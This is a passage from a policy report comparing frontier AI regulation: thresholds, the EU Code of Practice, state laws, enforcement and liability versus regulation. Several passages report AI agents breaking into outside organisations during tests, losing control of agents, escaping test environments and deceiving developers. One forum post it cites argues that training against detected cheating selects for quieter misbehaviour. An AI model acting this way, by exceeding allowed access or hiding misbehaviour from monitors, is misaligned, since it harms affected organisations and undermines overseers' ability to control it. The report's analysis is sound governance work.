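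The burden is much heavier for companies that sell ordinary AI products. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) argues that compliance could drive most AI start-ups out of business. It cites an EU estimate of €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17 percent of the development cost every year, and considers this an underestimate. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated the cost of compliance for a "high-risk" system (the AI Act's term for uses such as screening job applicants) at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. These figures are a good reason to exempt small firms from such rules, but they give little reason to oppose rules that apply only to frontier models.

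### Who the laws exempt

Legislators have mostly dealt with the problem by setting thresholds. The three state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million; Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains this threshold for Illinois. The original version of New York's law instead covered companies that spent at least $100 million on computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

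The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months, and a developer has to meet both.

| Law | Cut-off | The invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than $500 million in revenue last year | $2 billion: covered |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | $3 billion and $6 billion: covered |
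| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Below both: not covered |

The hypothetical developer would therefore need a published framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit, but no adequacy assessment. To reach the higher cut-off, it would have to increase its sales and raise its AI spending from an average of $2 billion a year to $3.3 billion. Its model can already hack at expert level, so the exemption depends little on how dangerous the model is.

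Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model for its own research and sold almost nothing would count as neither large nor very large. The state laws have the same gap. Replacing "and" with "or" would close it, but a company with large revenue from other businesses might then qualify after training a single frontier model.

Some of the bill's requirements also apply to smaller developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state laws set no such fine for small developers, so a start-up above the computing threshold could risk more under the federal bill than under any state law.

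Legislators also need a way to change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. This keeps the rules from spreading to smaller firms, but it assumes that dangerous models will keep getting more expensive. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $110 million in two years.

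### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for cut-offs of this kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want the law to apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and to cover those companies' risky activities as a whole.

They object to computing thresholds mainly because the thresholds measure the wrong thing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding because it reasoned for longer before answering. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. The amount of computing is also hard to define, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate training data or to repeat a run that failed halfway. Spending on research is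 easier for legislators to follow, and it changes more slowly than the technology.

Some risks come from how a developer runs its company rather than from any one model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank's own processes fail. It makes sense to regulate medicines one by one because what a maker does after shipping a medicine rarely makes it more dangerous.

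Company-based rules also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and again before any major decision likely to create new ones. A spending trigger gives a developer no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, since its duties don't depend on its test results.

A high enough trigger for regulation benefits small firms by exempting them altogether. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also recommended targeting developers, because a system's abilities now come from a combination of models, surrounding software and computing power.

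Ball and Ramakrishnan argue convincingly that a company would struggle to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and with so few firms at the frontier, a sham arrangement would be easy to spot. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws also count affiliates together.

They admit they have no good answer to the other objection. If models well behind the frontier become able to help with biological weapons, a spending limit will miss many of the companies that develop such models. Restricting who may possess these models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. But a developer could fall below the limit much sooner than this scenario suggests, for example by cheaply training its model on a larger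 model's answers. The original New York act had a clause for such derived models.

A company's budget is a reasonable basis for deciding who must test for danger, but it doesn't predict the results. As a compromise, the current laws impose their heavier duties only on companies above a certain size that have a model above 10^26 operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step. A developer can therefore avoid those duties by using less computing or by staying small. It would be safer to base routine paperwork on company size but require an outside assessment after a dangerous test result at any company.

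### What happened after the GDPR

The best measurements of how regulation affects competition in technology come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half. The law applied to apps used across Europe all at once, so the study had no clean comparison group, and other market changes may explain part of the fall.

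*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined the outside firms that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these vendors, and the market had become 17 percent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. Both overall changes faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

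*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits and a 26 percent cut in the data that firms stored. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The most reliable finding, according to the review, is that small firms bore the cost while large ones benefited from the concentration that followed.

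The numbers don't transfer to frontier AI, because the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, while a frontier law applies to perhaps a dozen companies. But websites seem to have dropped minor vendors partly because each one added legal risk, and a similar mechanism might operate in frontier AI. A bank, for example, might buy only from developers with a clean audit report and avoid a smaller one that the law exempts from auditing. A developer just below a cut-off could then have to pay for an audit anyway to win customers.

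### Whether incumbents write the rules for themselves

Some large developers support regulation. Anthropic backed SB 53, according to the California State Assembly. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI wants a federal standard to replace state laws, and that Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal oversight to verify voluntary audits. A company that already has a safety department would find such rules cheaper to follow than a new competitor would.

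But large companies do not act together. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) reports that CCIA, whose members include some of the biggest technology companies, also said the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models "imposes a disproportionate burden". Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models and warn that such limits would leave the market to a few closed developers. These companies have their own interest in the matter. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to both open and closed developers.

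The usual reply to the charge that compliance costs favor incumbents is that the cost of training already keeps almost everyone out. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of frontier models, cites projections that training a single model will cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. A firm that can raise such sums can afford the compliance costs that The Future Society estimated. This reply is convincing for the most expensive models, but less so for a newcomer that barely crosses the computing threshold. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates the cost of a training run of that size in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run cost $80 million, the $10 million fixed cost in the earlier example would add an eighth to that, and the proportion will rise as computing gets cheaper.

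Incumbents gain more when they help choose who judges them or learn the rules before others do. A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers would give them a say in who judges them. The White House's unpublished review framework gave some companies early knowledge of the rules. Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House on 4 August to read it, according to Gao. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of conversations about the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

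On 9 September, 28 organisations warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the White House AI framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, "enable regulatory capture", and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security. The signatories included Public Citizen, which usually wants more regulation, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less.

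The framework's exemption for open-weight models weakens part of the complaint, because open-source companies have less need to read rules that don't apply to them. But Gao reports that officials promised only to exempt open models for now, so their developers can't count on the exemption lasting.

The complaint is strongest for a smaller developer of closed models, like the invented one. If that developer lost an extra 30 days because it hadn't prepared the right evidence, and a tenth of its revenue depended on the new model, the delay would cost about $16 million, more than ten times The Future Society's estimate for a model trained with 10^26 operations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit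 that had sued for them.

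## How existing and proposed laws combine the mechanisms

Most laws combine two or more of these mechanisms, so a developer that sells its model worldwide has to deal with several at once. The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case, although its officials don't have to approve the argument before a model goes on sale.

### Europe's model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. According to CSET, a Georgetown research centre, these companies must test those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The full text of the relevant part is on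 the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove in some other way that it meets the Act's duties, which CSET expects to involve more paperwork and less legal certainty. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Andreas Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters another way. The Code is therefore likely to serve as the benchmark even for Meta.

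A signatory first writes a framework that covers all its models. The framework must address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable capability levels, names the safeguards each level requires, and explains why these limits keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed a capability or someone gets around its filters.

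The signatory then writes a report on each model. The part headed "reasons for proceeding" contains much of what a safety case would:

1. a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margins
2. the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
3. an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

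The second item requires the developer to list the conditions under which its own argument would no longer hold. None of the three American state laws requires this. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. It must also hand over all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's output from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, but five samples are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon failure. If one answer in 20 were dangerous, five samples would include no dangerous answers 77 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more.

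A signatory also promises to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, which California's law doesn't require. But the developer chooses the criteria for "acceptable", and nobody else has to agree with its conclusion before the release. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit most of the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly submits its reasons for going ahead.

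The public sees less than it does in California. The developer must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except those required by national security law, but has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code requires both the developer's own staff and independent evaluators to test a model. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, and the developer must give them enough time, computing power and access, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. For most risks, the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for a round of tests.

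A developer can skip this step in two situations. The first is when it searches early and still finds nobody qualified, though it must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The second exemption avoids needless repetition, but a danger everyone missed in the first model could go unexamined in its successors.

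After release, the developer must also give outside researchers free access. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are stronger than those METR had for its November assessment of Anthropic.

If the developer of the invented model had signed the Code, it would have to include human-directed cyberattacks in its assessment, which California doesn't require. It would also have to disclose the hired team's 180 hours and explain in a change log why it had lowered its own limit. If a criminal then used the model to attack the hospitals, the developer would have to report to the AI Office within two to five days of learning of the model's role, depending on the damage. But the attack could happen before the AI Office had finished reading the developer's argument.

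### What the AI Office can do with a weak report

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For the invented developer, 3 percent is $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum fine for one violation. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

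The Commission set out the procedure in a regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its evaluators can ask for a model's weights and source code, and can make the developer switch off any logging of their work. When choosing outside experts, the Commission considers whether they have had a contract with any developer in the past twelve months. A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. If the risk of serious harm appears urgent and the Commission provisionally finds that the company broke the law, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

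This power is close to a veto, but unlike a licensing authority, the AI Office has to find a problem first, usually in a product that people are already using. How well that works depends heavily on the office's staff.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By the estimate in the section on licensing, thoroughly reviewing 20 models a year would occupy about 27 of them. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and that the Commission would need to raise it or find a better one. Reviewing 200 models a year to the same standard would take about 270 people.

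The 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other rules without weakening these powers. The rules for high-risk uses now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

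### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

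In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said on the record only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December it had announced no fine, recall or formal proceeding over these incidents.

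The AI Act may not cover the break-ins, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models at the time. The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Code calls for signatories to manage risk during development as well as after release, which makes it awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's remit. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the exemption applies to this testing, Europe's rules will have the same gap as California's for models that escape before release.

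Reporting may have fallen short too. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their models. His complaint doesn't prove a violation, since OpenAI may still have been within the deadline or may have thought the duty didn't cover tests.

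Uuk also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The nonprofits want the Commission to use its full range of powers. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results. That is a sensible priority, because a detailed justification is of little use if nobody can tell whether its evidence is accurate.

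### The regimes compared

| Regime | Threshold | Safety argument | Filing | Outside check | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 operations | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Framework and model report | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Can restrict or recall a model; no approval needed |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | No | Published framework and model reports | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | None based on danger |
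| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 10^26 operations and two size cut-offs | No, but an assessor judges the largest developers' safeguards | Published framework and model reports | Yearly audit; licensed assessor for the largest | Commerce Secretary can act if catastrophe is imminent |
| US executive framework | Hacking ability | None known | Unpublished | Government testing for up to 30 days | Voluntary on paper |
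| China | Mainly services that can shape public opinion | No; numerical content tests | Filing or registration | State regulators | Officials can hold up registration |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations, with further criteria | No | Results of risk management | None required | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| United Kingdom | None in law | No | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None specific to frontier models |

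None of these regimes requires developers to buy insurance, and they leave compensation mostly to general liability law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI in general but adds safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria for how advanced and risky they are. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties resemble the EU's basic duties but don't require the detailed justification that the Code does. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which the invented developer earns in roughly five minutes. The ministry promised companies at least a year without fines. The law gives officials information and a basis for issuing orders, but the fine is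 too small to deter a frontier developer.

The United Kingdom has required safety cases in other industries for decades. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, it required offshore operators to have a regulator accept their safety case before they could operate. It does not require safety cases for frontier AI, although the governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share, and its researchers have helped adapt safety cases to AI.

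The institute has people who could judge a safety argument, while the EU has too few. The experts who led the drafting of Europe's safety chapter praised the institute for recruiting leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using an in-house team of headhunters and much higher pay than government usually offers. But Britain, unlike the EU, has no law that obliges a company to submit a safety argument.

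### Three ways of combining mechanisms

One mechanism can trigger another. In the EU, the computing threshold determines which developers have to justify their model's safety. This saves people from writing and reading long arguments about weak models, but either step can miss a dangerous one. If the threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous models and the review that follows catches 80 percent of those, the two together catch only 64 percent. Lawmakers can reduce the loss by adding a second trigger. For example, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, including after a warning from its panel of scientists. If that caught half of the dangerous models the threshold missed, the combined figure would rise to 72 percent.

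A law can also use one mechanism to check another. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish a framework and pay an auditor to check whether they followed it. According to Morrison Foerster, the lead auditor must sign the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. Outside readers and the auditor can each catch violations that the other misses. For example, if readers of the published documents noticed half of all broken promises, and an auditor with internal records independently noticed 80 percent, together they would find 90 percent. An auditor who relied only on the published documents would add much less, because the same omissions would mislead both.

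In the third arrangement, one mechanism compensates people for harm that another failed to prevent. American drug law combines liability with FDA approval in this way. The FDA had approved the label of Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, before a clinic's injection of it led to the amputation of the musician Diana Levine's forearm. A Vermont jury found that the label should have warned more strongly about that method of injection, and awarded Levine damages. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let the verdict stand, reasoning that FDA approval did not free the company from responsibility for its own warnings.

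Keeping a company liable after a regulator approves its product also gives the company a reason to keep looking for dangers. The FDA has limited staff to monitor the thousands of drugs on the market, and a drug's maker usually learns of new problems first. The same is true of a frontier AI developer, which sees every day how people try to get past its filters.

### When approval protects the company

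American law does the opposite for some medical devices. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The device had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that this approval barred his claims under state law, because the federal statute on medical devices forbids states from adding their own safety requirements. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's rules, but not one that followed rules that turned out to be inadequate.

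Such a shield would change the developer's incentives in the earlier liability example, where a $5 million filter prevented $9 million a year in expected damage to hospitals. A developer that might have to pay for that damage would buy the filter. If approval protected the developer from lawsuits, it would have a financial reason to buy the filter only if the regulator had thought to require it. The shield would also make approval much more valuable, so companies would push harder for lenient reviews.

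There is a case for some protection, because a jury sees only the person a device injured, while the regulator must also consider the patients it helped, and because the fifty states could impose conflicting standards. But that argument holds only if the regulator's review is reliable, which would be harder to ensure for AI than for medical devices.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive does nearly the reverse. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court presumes it was defective. Courts have yet to decide whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models count as such rules. If they do, a finding by the AI Office that a company breached them could help victims win compensation as well as lead to a fine.

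### Equivalence between state and federal rules

A developer covered by several regimes may have to report the same incident several times, under different deadlines and definitions. The American state laws partly address this with equivalence clauses, which let a company satisfy a state duty by following a comparable federal one.

Illinois has the most demanding clause. State officials must identify federal rules that are at least substantially as strict on incident reports, risk reduction and outside audits. A developer that declares it will rely on those rules then counts as complying with the matching state duties, to the extent that it meets the federal ones. Morrison Foerster points out that California and New York don't require the audits. A federal law that required only disclosure could therefore replace some duties in those two states but would not qualify in Illinois.

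Equivalence works better than abolishing the state rule, because the state duty remains if the federal one is weak or a company ignores it. However, the clauses cover only federal rules, so a European model report doesn't exempt a developer from any Illinois requirement, even though it contains more of a safety argument than any document the state requires.

### The dispute over preemption

Under federal preemption, Congress would override state AI laws, whether or not it replaced them with equivalent ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the main dispute is still over what Congress should do.

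The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It would have spared general laws, as well as rules about how companies offer or use AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). California's suit against OpenAI might have survived because it relies on general laws, but the draft probably would have blocked SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

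It is unclear exactly what else the clause would have covered, because many state laws don't separate development from use. For example, a rule on how companies offer chatbots to children would probably survive, but a rule that made them retrain the chatbot might not. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent. He would accept a clause that only replaced state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports with strong federal ones, but he doubts that a court would read the draft that narrowly.

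Even if the draft's rules simply replaced the states', what companies have to report would change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, the draft didn't require actual harm before an incident counted, so it could cover near misses that state law leaves out. But it dropped the states' category for models that deceive their developers. The draft also gave large developers up to a year after enactment to hire an outside assessor, so if the ban on state laws had taken effect immediately, there could have been less oversight than before during that year.

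The strongest argument for a single federal law is regulatory capacity. Bullock thinks the federal government has far more expertise and money for technical regulation than any state, and that it needs to start building capacity before a crisis. A single law would also give companies one set of deadlines. But neither argument requires Congress to override state law first. Congress could pass the federal rules, let developers use the states' equivalence clauses, and preempt the remaining state duties once the federal system had proved effective.

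### The Paris Call

International agreements could reduce the overlap between countries, but the newest one is too vague to have much effect. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

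The promise of outside testing adds almost nothing for a company that has already signed the EU's Code, which specifies when testing is required and how long it should take. Shared alerts could be more useful. If one developer's model finds a new way out of a test environment, other developers need to know within days, but neither the Code nor the American state laws require the company to tell its competitors. The signatories would still have to agree on what counts as serious, who gets the warning and how soon. Google and Meta, two of the companies that most need to be included, have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

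## Which mechanism fits which stage of knowledge about AI risk

Lawmakers who want several mechanisms must decide which to introduce first. Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks the science of AI safety is immature. Some conclude that governments should mainly collect information for now, others that companies should need permission to release a frontier model.

### How mature the field is

"Maturity" is vague, but five parts of it can be checked: whether experts agree on a list of hazards, whether test results predict harm, whether anyone knows how strong the safeguards are, whether officials know as much as developers, and whether records of past losses exist. In late 2026 the answers depend on the risk.

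| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list of hazards | Mostly | For known agents, less so for new ones | Partial |
| Tests that predict harm | To some extent | Doubtful | Poor |
| Safeguards of known strength | Only against known techniques | Only against known techniques | No |
| Officials know as much as developers | About attacks, but not about models | About weapons, but not about models | No |
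| Loss records | Many for ordinary breaches, few for AI | None for AI | Near misses, mostly unpublished |

Cyber risk is the best understood. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe risks that were hypothetical a year ago as documented concerns, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a real company during a hacking test, so the skills that such tests measure carry over to the real world. Intelligence agencies have also studied hacking for decades. Knowledge is weakest about safeguards. Anthropic could report that its new filter blocked one known technique more than 99 percent of the time, but not how well it would block techniques nobody had reported.

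For biological weapons, governments keep official lists of dangerous pathogens, but it is uncertain how well tests of AI models predict harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 percent of those with access to chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The trial shows that a high exam score is poor evidence that a model helps people in a laboratory, though today's models are much stronger and a repeat might find a difference.

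Knowledge about loss of control is the least mature. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment if one arose. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but California's officials learned this only by investigating. Trout notes that frontier AI is not yet causing frequent disasters, which leaves insurers and courts with little to learn from.

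### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) is the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits and when to regulate. It names four factors: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their models than officials do. This favours liability, because a developer that expects to pay for harm can use that knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent it. The argument is weaker for risks involving pathogens or hostile states, where officials may know more about the danger.

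A liable party is more likely to be able to pay for an attack like the one on the hospitals, which would cost $300 million, than for a $200 billion disaster. This favours liability for the attack and regulation for the disaster. Many victims will never trace the harm to a model, so they are unlikely to sue, which also favours regulation.

Liability costs less to administer because courts act only after someone is harmed, but lawsuits are expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only about half of the money awarded in these lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Regulation is also unusually cheap for frontier AI because there are so few developers. At $300,000 each, the 27 reviewers from the licensing estimate would cost about $8 million a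 year.

For catastrophes, Shavell's factors mostly favour regulation. That matches the pattern he saw in existing law, which leaves ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulates major hazards to health and the environment.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge about individual firms and some firms escape liability. Suppose developers A and C have dangerous models, while developer B has a weak one. A basic filter costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of expected harm at A and at C, but only $0.3 million at B. A strong filter costs $5 million a year and prevents three times as much harm. A and B expect to pay for any harm they cause, while C is nearly bankrupt and ignores lawsuits. The regulator can't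 tell whose model is dangerous, so it has to set the same rule for everyone.

| Policy | What the developers install | Yearly benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | A: strong; B and C: nothing | $4.0 million |
| Basic filter required, no liability | All: basic | $3.3 million |
| Strong filter required, no liability | All: strong | $3.9 million |
| Basic filter required, with liability | A: strong; B and C: basic | $5.3 million |

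The regulator should require the strong filter if there is no liability, but only the basic one if there is, since A will then buy the strong filter anyway and the rule is needed mainly for C. A modest set of mandated safeguards therefore makes more sense in a country with working liability law than in one without it.

### Transparency or principles first

John Bailey's October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute argues that transparency should come first because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A disclosure law is also cheap, and a legislature can correct it without dismantling a large agency. Most importantly, it can produce information that the other mechanisms lack, such as incident counts for insurers, test results for regulators and written promises for auditors.

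Evidence may also be easier to collect now than later. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, points out that today's misaligned models are "loud", meaning that they cheat openly and hide it badly. Developers can only train against misbehaviour they detect, which the post argues mostly selects for quieter misbehaviour. If so, a law under which reporting starts in 2029 could miss the most informative years.

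But starting with transparency can inform later rules only if the law collects the right evidence. California's law probably leaves out most near misses, which are the most important evidence about loss of control. The state also hadn't published its first yearly report on incidents when Governor Gavin Newsom proposed further rules on 18 November, less than eleven months after the law took effect. He called for baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, an emergency shutdown power and a cap on AI systems that improve themselves (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

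The plan of Schuett and colleagues to start with principles and add detailed rules later rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
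- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They say more detailed rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. Nearly all of them still look right for loss of control. The assumption about expertise is weaker for cyber risk, at least in countries whose security agencies help the regulator. Detailed rules on weight security could therefore come years before those on testing for misalignment.

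### Whether safety cases need settled science

Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases because developers hold most of the expertise and the technology moves fast. On this view, immature science is a reason to start with safety cases. A regulator can't write a good rule about a danger it doesn't understand, but it can ask a company to explain why the danger is acceptable and then look for gaps in the explanation. Researchers can also use those gaps to decide what to study next.

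The opposite view is that safety cases should come last. AI developers have to defend their methods as well as their conclusions, because they lack the kind of accepted methods that aircraft engineers use to estimate how often a part fails. Feakins and colleagues report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for a release may stop looking for reasons against it. Ajeya Cotra's doubts about verification also support leaving safety cases until last.

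Feakins and colleagues think this objection applies to safety cases done badly, since a proper one collects evidence about risk from the start of development. That is true, but a company under pressure to release may well do one badly. The most important factor is whether a weak argument prevents release. If it does, uncertainty counts against the developer, which then has a reason to find better evidence. If the company can release anyway, Greenblatt's worry is justified, and publishing the raw evidence would be more useful.

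### Approval before the science is ready

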